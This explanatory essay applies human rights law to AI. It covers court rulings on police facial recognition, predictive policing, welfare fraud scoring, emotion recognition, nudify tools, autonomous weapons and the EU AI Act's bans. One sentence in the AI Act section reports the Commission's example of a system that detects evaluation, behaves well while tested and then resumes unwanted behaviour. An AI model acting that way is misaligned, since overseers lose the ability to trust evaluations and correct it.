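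That policy allows face recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. To find crime hotspots, the police divide London into hexagons 400 metres across and select those in which the crime rate, or its rise, is in the top quarter for the local police area. An expert for the claimants calculated that the hotspot rule would let the police put cameras in 85 per cent of London, and later reduced the figure to 62 per cent. Holgate and Farbey considered these figures unhelpful. They had to decide whether rules or the whims of individual officers determined where the cameras went, and a rule can be clear even if it covers most of a city. They dismissed the claim.

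The judges ruled only on the question of a basis in law because the challenge was narrow. According to the High Court of Justice's press summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the claimants did not argue that face recognition was unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) also stresses that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

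The judges declined to consider the consequences of permanent cameras because that "would involve speculation". Two months later, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that the force planned to mount cameras on lampposts and similar structures in Soho and the West End by the end of the year. During a six-month trial in the borough of Croydon, more than 470,000 people had passed such cameras and the police had made 173 arrests.

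**Glukhin (European Court of Human Rights, 2023).** The European court came closer to condemning a use of AI outright in a Russian case. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a banner and a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of this online and arrested him in the metro a week later. They apparently used face recognition to identify him from the pictures and live face recognition cameras to find him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €280) for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration with a "quickly assembled" object.

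Glukhin could not prove how the police had found him, because Russian law did not require them to keep a record that he could see. The European court still accepted that they had used face recognition, partly because nothing else explained how quickly they had identified him and the government did not deny it. In July 2023 the court unanimously found violations of private life and freedom of expression. It strongly doubted the quality of the Russian law, but based its decision on whether using the technology was necessary. The court reasoned that such an intrusive technology requires a high level of justification, and that Glukhin had protested peacefully and committed a minor offence that endangered nobody. It found that using face recognition against someone exercising freedom of expression was "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society".

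No audit or watchlist rule would have helped Russia here, because the court condemned the purpose for which it used face recognition, which was to pursue a peaceful protester for a trivial offence. The court accepted that the police may need the technology to fight serious crime. A government could turn this judgment directly into a prohibition, whereas the SyRI and Bridges judgments would mainly help it write better safeguards.

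### The High Commissioner's test

A court usually finds a violation only after someone has been affected and sued. In his June 2026 report, the High Commissioner, Volker Türk, describes how states should find violations earlier, through human rights due diligence. Lawyers usually associate this process with companies, but he treats it as an obligation of states. *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, a University of Valladolid commentary by García Salamanca, traces the argument to older cases in international law, including the Trail Smelter arbitration over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States. Türk's report also draws on a 2025 opinion on climate change by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which requires more thorough risk assessment and independent monitoring.

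A state should start by assessing a system's likely effects on human rights. According to the CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the assessment should include independent audits and monitoring under real conditions, and affected communities should take part. It should also cover collective and cumulative harm, which individual complaints can easily miss.

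The report's advice to give up or prohibit some systems as a last resort rests on the precautionary principle, under which a government may have to act against a serious risk before it has full proof of harm. García Salamanca's account applies this to risks that a state cannot adequately assess or reduce, while the summaries by the CADE Project and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre mention only risks that it cannot effectively reduce. The difference matters for opaque systems. If being unable to assess a risk is enough, a welfare ministry should give up a scoring program that nobody can examine, even without evidence that it has harmed anyone.

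Ignorance also does not excuse a state. The report's test is what the state knew or ought to have known, as García Salamanca explains, and researchers have already documented algorithmic bias and errors from automation. He concludes that the burden of proof in effect moves to the state, which must show that a system is safe before people have to show that it has harmed them. His interpretation goes somewhat further than existing law. Under the human rights treaties, a state generally has to justify an interference once a person has shown that it occurred. On his reading, the state would have to produce its evidence before it switched the system on.

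The London judgment shows what difference the burden of proof could make. The claimants pointed out that the police seemed to have reused watchlists, because lists of exactly the same length, between about 10,000 and 17,000 names, appeared more than once. Holgate and Farbey agreed that this was not easy to explain, but they reached no conclusion because the claimants had not prepared their case in a way that allowed one. If the burden of proof had been on the police, they would have had to explain the repetition or stop reusing the lists.

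Proof also requires access to information. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the report recommends removing excessive trade-secret claims that keep people from getting justice. In Bridges, the manufacturer had refused on commercial grounds to reveal details of its training data. A state that accepts such a refusal may be unable to show that its system complies.

The High Commissioner does not propose a body that could force a state to carry out these assessments. García Salamanca notes that the report ends by recommending that states use the advisory services of the High Commissioner's office.

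### Objections

At least for states that have ratified the treaties, the compliance standard largely repeats existing law, so some lawyers would say it adds nothing. But it can still change when and how somebody applies that law. Shany (2025) argues in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* that the harmful effects of AI are often so dispersed and hard to see that enforcement through individual victims is largely ineffective. Someone who doesn't know that a program has scored her will not sue, but a duty to examine the application in advance does not depend on her finding out. The standard therefore adds something only if governments organise such examinations.

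Another objection is that technology is neutral and only people's uses of it can violate rights. This is mostly true of models but less convincing for products, because developers build many products for one purpose. A program designed to pick out worshippers for arrest has no innocent use worth protecting. Shany adds that scale matters even when software takes over a job from people. A camera system can check every face in a crowd, while an officer can watch only a few. He suggests that a state may therefore need stronger reasons to use AI for a task than to assign it to people.

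British judges have been reluctant to count scale in this way. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal held that a negligible effect on one passer-by does not become weightier because the same thing happens to many others. On that view, each of the 470,000 people who passed the cameras in Croydon lost almost nothing, and 173 arrests easily outweigh that loss. But the police scanned about 2,700 people for every arrest, and the answer is much less obvious if one adds their losses together. The High Commissioner's insistence on cumulative harm suggests adding them. This method is more convincing when the harm exists only at scale, as when people stop going to demonstrations because they expect the police to identify everyone there. A court that considers each scan separately will miss that harm because no single scan causes it.

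The proportionality test can lead to a ban because courts apply it to general rules as well as to individual cases. The Hague court weighed the SyRI legislation as a whole and disapplied it for everyone. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights found the United Kingdom's blanket retention of DNA and fingerprints from unconvicted people disproportionate, without assessing each person's case. Legislators also have some freedom to adopt bans without exceptions. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the same court narrowly upheld a complete ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, partly because case-by-case decisions would have risked disputes and abuse. A parliament could defend a ban on identifying peaceful protesters on similar grounds, since the police would otherwise judge the exceptions themselves. It would still have to show that milder rules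 would not work nearly as well.

Vagueness is a more serious problem. A government that dislikes a chatbot or a tool for getting around censorship could claim it violates the rights of others, such as their right to reputation, and cite the Council when blocking it. The Council was already discussing AI and free expression in June 2026, according to *Freedom of Expression in the Digital Sphere* (Dolgoff, 2026). The resolution, sponsored by eight governments with very different records on free speech, gives governments that want to block such tools a somewhat better excuse than they had before.

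On paper, human rights law limits bans on speech tools. Such a ban restricts freedom of expression, so it must itself pass the four-part test. A statute that outlawed "AI applications that violate human rights" would probably fail the first part, which requires a clear basis in law. In the London case, Holgate and Farbey used a test from the UK Supreme Court, under which a measure must not give officials "a discretion so broad" that its scope depends on their will. The statute would give the communications ministry that kind of discretion over which chatbots were illegal. The compliance standard is clear enough as an instruction to governments about their own conduct, but a law that punishes developers or blocks products has to name the practices it forbids.

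## Which AI systems the call could reach

Neither ATS nor Shany mentions a list of forbidden systems in resolution 63/15, but UN experts have given examples of systems they consider unacceptable. In 2025 Lyra Jakulevičienė, who chairs the UN's working group on business and human rights, asked states to draw red lines around systems that are "fundamentally incompatible with human rights". According to ReliefWeb, she named real-time remote facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing.

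Under the compliance standard, each kind of system falls into one of three categories. It is *always incompatible* with human rights if no safeguard could make its use lawful. It is *conditional* if known safeguards could make its use lawful, even though many operators lack them. It is *open* if nobody yet has the facts or the agreed law needed to decide. The six kinds of system below include at least one example of each.

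### Live facial recognition by police

A camera, usually on a parked van, films people as they walk past. Software compares each face with every picture on a watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. When a score passes a threshold the police have chosen, an officer gets an alert, looks at both pictures and decides whether to stop the person. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong alerts but lets more wanted people walk by. A longer watchlist produces more wrong alerts, because the software compares each passer-by with more strangers.

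The scanning affects everyone's privacy. Wrong alerts can also lead to discrimination if they fall more often on one group, and cameras near a demonstration affect freedom of assembly.

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how rare wanted people are. Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras and 50 of them are on the watchlist. The system finds 90 per cent of those 50, producing 45 correct alerts. It also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other 99,950 people, producing about 100 wrong alerts. Only 31 per cent of the roughly 145 alerts point to the right person, yet the manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the system ignores 99.9 per cent of innocent passers-by. Because there are about 2,000 innocent passers-by for every wanted person, even this small error rate produces more wrong alerts than correct ones.

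With a lower rate of wrong alerts, the same crowd gives a very different result:

| People wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 1 in 6,000 | 45 | about 17 | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 45 | about 10 | 82% |
| 1 in 315,000 | 45 | fewer than 1 | 99% |

The share of correct alerts also depends on where the camera is. If only five wanted people walk past instead of 50, a system that errs once in 10,000 gives an average of 4.5 correct alerts for every 10 wrong ones, and the share of correct alerts drops from 82 per cent back to 31 per cent. A camera outside a village school would therefore be less reliable than the same camera at a busy station.

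The rate of one in 6,000 comes from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which in 2023 published a test of the software used by police in London and South Wales. About 400 volunteers walked past police cameras among the public. At the threshold the laboratory recommended as fair, the software identified 89 per cent of the volunteers. It wrongly flagged one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 pictures, and one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. At lower thresholds it made more mistakes with Black faces than with others.

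The false-alert rate of one in 315,000 comes from the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology on London's streets. In the year to September 2025, the force scanned about 3.1 million faces and received 2,077 alerts. Its annual report on the technology counted ten as false, so more than 99 per cent were correct. Roughly one passer-by in 1,500 was a correct match, not far from the one in 2,200 in the example. Nearly all of the increase from 31 per cent to more than 99 per cent therefore comes from the lower rate of false alerts.

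Older figures were far worse. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts were wrong. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the London trials of 2018 and 2019 and could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. People who still object to live facial recognition mainly because it does not work are relying on evidence from that period.

The London figures are limited, though, because the police classify the alerts themselves and cannot count the wanted people the cameras missed. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, and the share depends partly on which neighbourhoods the vans visited, but the pattern is a reason to publish the figures for every deployment.

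Better accuracy would reduce wrongful stops like Shaun Thompson's near London Bridge, but even a system that never made a mistake would have to scan all 100,000 people to find the 50. The London figures include 962 arrests, or one for about every 3,300 faces scanned. The other people scanned gained at most a somewhat safer street, and their only practical way to refuse was to take another route.

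In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38 per cent of respondents aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where the police used facial recognition. Survey answers are weak evidence of behaviour, but if even a fraction of these respondents stayed away, the effect on demonstrations would be considerable. Greater accuracy would not solve this problem, because protesters who fear being identified have more to fear from a system that works.

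Whether facial recognition violates human rights probably depends on how it is used, though Jakulevičienė takes a stronger view. A van that looks for murder suspects for an afternoon, with a short watchlist and clear rules, can probably pass the four-part test for limits on rights. Identifying peaceful protesters fails that test, as the European Court of Human Rights found in Glukhin's case. Permanent cameras across a whole city are the hardest case, and the answer depends on whether judges start to add up the small losses of everyone who walks past. If they do, Jakulevičienė's description may well be right for such networks.

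### Predictive policing

Some predictive policing programs divide a city into squares, often about 150 metres across, and estimate where a crime is most likely during the next shift. Others rank named people by their likelihood of committing a crime or becoming a victim. Both kinds learn from police records, such as crime reports, stops and arrests.

Police records reflect both crime and police activity, and a program cannot easily separate the two. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but the police have recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second because they patrolled the first more. A program that sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded offences will choose the first one every day. If the patrol finds one offence a day, the record after 100 days will be 160 offences to 40. The first district will then appear to have four times as much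 dealing as the second, although the two still have the same amount.

In a 2018 mathematical analysis, Danielle Ensign and colleagues found that the feedback can escalate in this way, and that a program can dampen it by giving less weight to offences that its own patrols discovered. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had simulated the effect in 2016, using drug arrests from Oakland, California. The program would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, though surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs about equally. The problem is smaller for burglary because victims report it wherever the police patrol.

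Field evidence on predictive policing is mixed and mostly about ten years old. George Mohler and colleagues ran a randomised trial with the Los Angeles police, published in 2015, in which patrols followed either a program's map or a human analyst's map, depending on the day. The program predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts, and the patrols that followed it reduced crime by about 7 per cent. Several of the researchers had founded the company that sold the program, so the evidence would be stronger if independent researchers repeated the trial.

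Journalists at The Markup reached a much less favourable result in 2023, when they compared 23,631 of the same company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes that people later reported there. Fewer than 100 matched, which is under half a per cent. A fair test would compare the program with squares chosen at random or by an experienced officer, because each prediction covered one small square for one shift, and most squares have no crime on most days. Still, with so few matches, a patrol can infer little from a prediction about the people it meets in a square.

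Predictive lists of people have done worse. In 2013 the Chicago police drew up a list of 426 people whom a program rated most likely to be involved in a shooting. The city had presented the list partly as a way to protect the people on it. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood found that those people were no less likely to become victims than similar people who were not listed, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police had apparently used the list to look for suspects.

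Such programs have spread despite weak results. In a 2025 report, Amnesty International counted 32 British police forces with place-based tools and 11 with tools that assess individuals. In August 2025, the British government announced a crime-prediction map of England and Wales, which it wants to complete by 2030.

Non-discrimination and liberty are the rights most obviously at stake. The police normally need grounds to suspect a particular person before they stop or arrest anyone, which gives a fairly clear line between using a program to direct patrols and using it to decide whom to search. If a burglary program sends a patrol car down one street, the residents lose little, and the force can check whether the pattern is fair. But an officer who searches a man because a program gave him a high score has no evidence about anything the man did. The search would be arbitrary even if the score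 were statistically sound, since most people with high scores will be innocent of whatever the officer is looking for.

Predictive policing is therefore acceptable only under certain conditions, which are strict for programs that rank people. The police may use a forecast to decide where to go or whom to offer help, but they need other evidence before they search someone or use force. Jakulevičienė's red line fits programs that rank people much better than it fits those that map places.

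### Risk scoring for welfare fraud

The authorities investigate some past claimants and record whether they find anything wrong. A program then looks for characteristics those claimants shared, such as frequent changes of address, and gives each new applicant a score. Caseworkers investigate the applicants with the highest scores. An investigation can delay or stop a payment that someone needs for rent, which puts the right to social security at stake. The rights to privacy and non-discrimination are also at stake.

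The program learns only from the people the authorities chose to investigate. If caseworkers examined single mothers closely and glanced at everyone else, the records will contain many errors by single mothers and few by others. Police records have the same problem, but the authorities here can remedy it by investigating a random sample of claimants and learning from the results, which police forces mostly cannot do.

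Amsterdam made one of the most serious attempts to build a fair system of this kind. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described it in June 2025 after getting access to the model and the city's data. The city's program, Smart Check, flagged applications for investigation using 15 characteristics, which did not include nationality or gender. Its first version still wrongly flagged people of non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The developers changed the weights of the training cases until the difference had largely disappeared, and in 2023 the city tried the program on about 1,600 real applications. In that trial, it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation, and the city abandoned the project.

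Amsterdam had consulted claimants, hired outside experts and tested for bias before the trial, so carelessness does not explain the failure. A correction that worked on old data failed on new applicants. But the city found the fault because it ran a limited trial and measured the result, and it stopped the program before it could affect everyone. Defenders and opponents of welfare scoring can both cite the case, but it best supports the view that an agency has to keep testing a system after switching it on.

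Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to pick out suspicious requests for advance payments of its main benefit. The department's own fairness analysis, which campaigners obtained in 2024, found significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department replied that an official always makes the final decision.

Human review can prevent the worst outcomes, as Michigan's experience without it showed. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's unemployment system checked claims for discrepancies and, in many cases, declared people guilty of fraud without any official's involvement. The state demanded repayment with heavy penalties and took the money from wages and tax refunds. Officials later reviewed 22,427 of the automatic decisions and found that 93 per cent were wrong. La Télé reports that the resolution demands human control, a requirement that would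 apply directly to such a system.

However, a human signature is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A caseworker with 80 files and a screen full of red scores may just accept them. She can correct a score only if she has time, can see the reasons for it, and will not be punished for overruling it.

Whether the call reaches welfare scoring depends on the system. Governments have a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, and a score that only decides which file an official opens first is a mild measure if it works. The Dutch court that struck down the SyRI legislation objected mainly to secrecy. The judgment on a given system depends on whether someone independent can test it on real claimants and make the agency stop using it. Many existing systems would fail on that ground alone.

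### Emotion recognition

Emotion recognition software estimates what someone feels from their face, voice or posture. Companies sell it for job interviews, classrooms, call centres and border checks. In a typical version, people label thousands of photographs of faces as "angry", "happy" or "afraid". A neural network then learns to predict which label those people would give a new photograph.

So the software learns how a face looks to others rather than what the person feels. Even judging how a face looks has no clear right answer. For AffectNet, a widely used collection of facial photographs from 2017, the researchers had two people label each of 36,000 pictures, and the two agreed only about 61 per cent of the time.

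The step from expression to feeling is even weaker. In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who began with different views of emotion, reviewed more than 1,000 studies. They found that adults scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when they are angry, and that people also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. A program that inferred anger from scowls would therefore miss most anger, even if it detected every scowl, and would wrongly label many people who are concentrating as angry.

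AI has since become much better at some tasks that involve emotions. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly on average, against 56 per cent for the human volunteers in the original studies. Test-takers read a description of a situation and say what someone would probably feel or should do, so the tests measure knowledge about people in general. They don't measure whether a system can tell from a silent job applicant's face that the applicant is lying, and the face may not show this.

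A lie detector's accusations are even less reliable when few people lie. iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project, developed an automated interviewer to detect lies from travellers' faces. In a small test with 32 people, it judged about 75 per cent of the answers correctly. If it were equally accurate at a border with 100,000 travellers, 100 of whom were lying, it would catch 75 liars and accuse almost 25,000 truthful people, so only about 3 in every 1,000 accusations would be right.

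All these uses affect privacy, and they may also affect the freedom to hold an opinion, which is absolute. A government that scanned an audience for signs of contempt during a leader's speech would be trying to punish people for thoughts they had kept to themselves. That use is always incompatible with human rights, whether or not the software works.

For other uses, the software fails the legal test of necessity if it cannot tell what people feel. If it one day can, it would pass that test but be harder to justify in another way, because it would be far more intrusive. People would lose the ability to keep their feelings to themselves in an interview or a classroom.

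A few uses may avoid both problems. A program that warns lorry drivers when they are falling asleep measures closed eyelids, which are visible, and some people with autism might choose an aid that describes the expressions of people around them. The general question remains open because the science could change and nobody knows whether an accurate system would be proportionate. For consequential decisions about individuals, current evidence justifies at least a moratorium.

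### Tools that make sexual images of real people

"Nudify" programs turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic picture of that person naked or in a sexual scene. An image generator fills in the body using what it has learned from other pictures, so the result does not show anyone's real body. The person is still recognisable, and viewers often cannot tell that the body is generated.

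Cassidy Gibson and colleagues studied 20 easily accessible nudify websites in a paper for the 2025 USENIX Security conference. Most explicitly targeted images of women. Some accepted ordinary credit cards, and many offered to show the person pictured in a sexual position of the customer's choice. The researchers examined what the sites advertised and how they took payment, so their findings cannot be used to estimate how many people the images harm.

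In a 2025 study, Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, asked 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 about such images. About one in 17 said that someone had made such an image of them, and one in eight said they knew a victim personally. Respondents can be wrong in either direction, and some victims never find out or may be too ashamed to tell a survey, but the practice is plainly no longer confined to celebrities.

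General-purpose systems can produce the same images on a much larger scale. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs the women had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. "Sexualised" included pictures in underwear or swimwear, and the researchers could not always tell whether the person was real or had consented, so the total for non-consensual images of real people would be lower.

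These tools differ from the other five kinds of system because their users are mostly private people, not state agencies. The issues are the state's duty to protect, the victims' rights to privacy, reputation and freedom from discrimination, and the special protection that human rights law gives children. A call on states to refrain from using unlawful AI would therefore have no effect on these tools, and only a law that binds companies and users would help.

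The verdict "always incompatible" seems to hold even though states may limit privacy. The four-part test requires a legitimate aim, and it is hard to think of one that requires a realistic sexual image of an identifiable person who has not agreed to it. Forbidding such images would be a small loss to free expression, because a cartoonist can still mock a president's vanity with a drawing that nobody mistakes for a photograph. Audits do not help, because the victim suffers more when the software works better.

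Whether an AI system should be banned depends on its purpose. A government can ban a website that exists to undress people in photographs, because it has no substantial lawful use. Millions of people use general image generators to make things like birthday cards and advertisements, so the sensible rule for those is a duty to prevent this abuse, with a penalty for makers who do not try. Makers can block requests to undress real people, and X restricted Grok after the protests.

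### Autonomous weapons

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says autonomous weapons are usually described as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A soldier who launches one decides roughly where and when it will operate, and its sensors and software then determine what or whom it strikes.

Naval guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles are weapons of this kind and have been in service since about 1980. Few people object to them, because they fire at fast metal objects over open water. The dispute is mainly about weapons that would choose people as targets or operate for a long time in places where civilians live.

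Autonomous weapons put the right to life at stake. The covenant on civil and political rights forbids *arbitrary* killing, and in war the law of armed conflict largely determines what counts as arbitrary. Under that law, an attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and must cancel an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An autonomous weapon would also have to tell a soldier surrendering from one reaching for a gun. The Human Rights Committee's 2018 general comment on the right to life says that states should not develop and operate such weapons unless someone has established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. This compliance standard places the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapon.

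Little public evidence could meet that burden. Armies do not publish error rates for their weapons as the London police do for their cameras. In *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva in June 2026, Human Rights Watch warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can do the testing and evaluation that its lawful use depends on. The organisation campaigns for a treaty, but its warning is plausible. Engineers cannot test a weapon on real civilians the way they can test face recognition on 400 volunteers in a street, and an enemy will try to make the battlefield unlike the test range.

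Most of the reported use so far involves systems that recommend targets to people. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, and that the army knew about 10 per cent of the selections were wrong. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check information. If the officers' account is right, a person approved every strike but exercised very little control.

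Speed may erode human control in other armies as well. Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, told journalists on 20 October 2026 that AI was crowding out human decisions in war, including in the nuclear domain. UN News' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports him saying that AI shortens the time between finding a target and striking it. A commander who waits for a careful human check may then lose to one who does not, which gives each side a reason to weaken its safeguards.

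#### The talks in Geneva

States negotiate about these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its parties told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the experts draft rules while governments still disagreed about whether they would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft, the "rolling text", from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states supported that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

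The experts held their last session shortly before the Human Rights Council met in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says their final report understated how far the talks had come but was good enough to start negotiating a treaty. A conference of the parties in Geneva in November was to decide whether to begin negotiations.

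At that conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026, the parties agreed to hold further talks and to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether those rules would be legally binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure caused some formal meetings to be cancelled, and delegates spent much of the last night arguing over a few words. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the outcome a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

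The diplomat's description seems about right. After more than ten years of talks about whether to write rules, governments now have a task and a date. But all 128 parties must agree on the result, so any of the three opponents can block a binding text in 2028 as they did in 2026. Some observers told Reuters that willing states should prepare to negotiate elsewhere. A treaty made that way could come sooner and go further, but it would probably not include the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

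Three days after the decision, the UN Security Council held a debate on technology and conflict. Speaking there for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Spoljaric (2026) argued in *ICRC president* that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. Since 2021 the committee has recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and limiting the rest. Its proposal is useful here because it divides weapons by purpose and predictability without restricting the underlying software.

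#### Does the resolution cover military use?

The call probably covers military AI in general terms, but there is no sign that it deals with weapons specifically. Shany's summary for the Institute for Ethics in AI mentions the law of armed conflict, which would hardly be relevant if the text covered only civilian systems. Neither he nor ATS reports an exclusion of military AI like the one in the General Assembly's 2024 resolution. Taken literally, the demand for human control of every decision that involves AI would rule out any weapon that selects its own targets.

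There are good reasons to think the call does not cover military AI. When Bangladesh and Egypt announced the draft in August 2026, they spoke of health care, education, public services and economic opportunity. Neither mentioned armed forces, according to the UN transcript. The Council also has a separate series on military technology, which began with *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022). Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay sponsored that draft, and only Austria belongs to the 2026 core group. Governments that had just spent years in Geneva avoiding the word "binding" would also not have let a human rights resolution banning autonomous weapons pass without a vote.

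The High Commissioner's June report is clearer on this point. The CADE Project notes that the report's call for due diligence extends to high-risk military uses. A defence ministry that followed it would have to look for likely harm before buying a weapon.

It is unsettled whether autonomous weapons as a whole are unlawful. A weapon whose operator cannot foresee what it will attack is already unlawful, because nobody can direct it at a military target. Automatic missile defences can comply with the law. A weapon that searches for fighters to attack in a defined area for a limited time falls between these cases, and states disagree about the facts and the law. They do not know how reliably it would recognise a civilian, and they have not agreed how much a commander must know and control before an attack counts as a human decision.

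### The six verdicts

The table gives the likely verdict for each kind of system in its usual form. A particular use can warrant a harsher verdict, as when police use face recognition to find peaceful protesters.

| System | Main rights at stake | Likely verdict | The fact on which it turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Privacy, assembly, non-discrimination | Conditional | Whom the police put on the watchlist, and how much of the public they scan to find them |
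| Predictive policing | Non-discrimination, liberty | Conditional | Whether officers need other evidence before they act against a person |
| Risk scoring for welfare fraud | Social security, privacy, non-discrimination | Conditional | Whether an independent body can test the system on real claimants and stop it |
| Emotion recognition | Privacy, freedom of opinion | Open | Whether outward signs reveal what a particular person feels |
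| Tools that make sexual images of real people without consent | Privacy, reputation, non-discrimination, children's rights | Always incompatible | The absence of consent |
| Autonomous weapons | Life | Open | Whether the person who activates the weapon can foresee and limit what it attacks |

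## The prohibited practices in the EU AI Act

The verdicts in the table above come from applying one general test to six kinds of system, whereas Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists specific practices that nobody may carry out. Article 5 does not prohibit practices missing from the list, although other parts of the Act or other laws may restrict them. The list had eight entries when it took effect on 2 February 2025. Two more, on sexual images and child abuse material, joined it on 2 December 2026.

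### How the list works

The AI Act sorts systems into four tiers by risk. Article 5 covers the top tier and prohibits practices whose risks the EU considers unacceptable. Below it are high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, which companies may sell if they manage the risks, keep documentation and provide for human oversight. Chatbots and some other systems are subject only to disclosure requirements, and the Act sets no requirements for the rest.

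Each ban covers one or more of three acts. A company *places a system on the market* when it first offers it in the EU, whether paid or free. It *puts a system into service* when it supplies it to a customer for first use, or starts using a system it built for itself. *Use* covers everything after that. The Act calls whoever develops and supplies a system the provider, and an organisation that uses one under its own authority the deployer. Seven of the eight original bans cover all three acts, so unlike the General Assembly's 2023 formula, they stop sales as well as use. The other, on live face recognition by police, covers only use.

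The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) came out two days after the bans took effect. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, arguing that violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines.

### Manipulation and exploitation

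The first ban concerns harmful manipulation. According to the European Commission, it applies only if four conditions are all present:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people do not consciously notice, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The technique is meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
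4. The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. A chatbot that copies a woman's voice, pretends to be her and persuades her father to transfer his savings meets all the conditions. If a shop's chatbot invents a deadline to sell him a €20 kettle, it also deceives him, but the harm is hardly significant, and he would have to rely on consumer law.

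The ban on manipulation does not require intent. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because users give it better ratings when it uses them. Its examples of deceptive techniques include a system detecting that it is being evaluated, behaving well during the evaluation, and then resuming the unwanted behaviour. By contrast, a chatbot that merely gets facts wrong probably falls outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards.

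The ban on exploiting vulnerability also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. The system must exploit a weakness that comes from a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, but it need not use any special technique. A program that picks out people deep in debt and steers them towards ruinous loans could fall under the ban even if its offers were truthful. Loneliness is not a listed weakness, so an app that preys on lonely adults of working age would usually be prohibited only if it met the conditions of the manipulation ban.

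### Scoring people and predicting crime

The Act specifically prohibits social scoring, which Bachelet wanted governments to ban in 2021. The ban applies to systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known or predicted personal characteristics, when the score leads to worse treatment. That treatment must either occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, as when a city puts a family lower on the housing list because of the parents' parking fines, or be unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban covers companies as well as public authorities.

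Most welfare scoring appears to fall outside the ban on social scoring. The European Commission classes systems that decide who is entitled to benefits as high-risk, and considers them prohibited only if they also meet the conditions for social scoring. A fraud score based on a claimant's earlier benefit claims uses related data, so anyone challenging it would have to show that the resulting treatment was unjustified or disproportionate. Applying the ban can therefore still require a proportionality test, even though the list of prohibited practices is closed.

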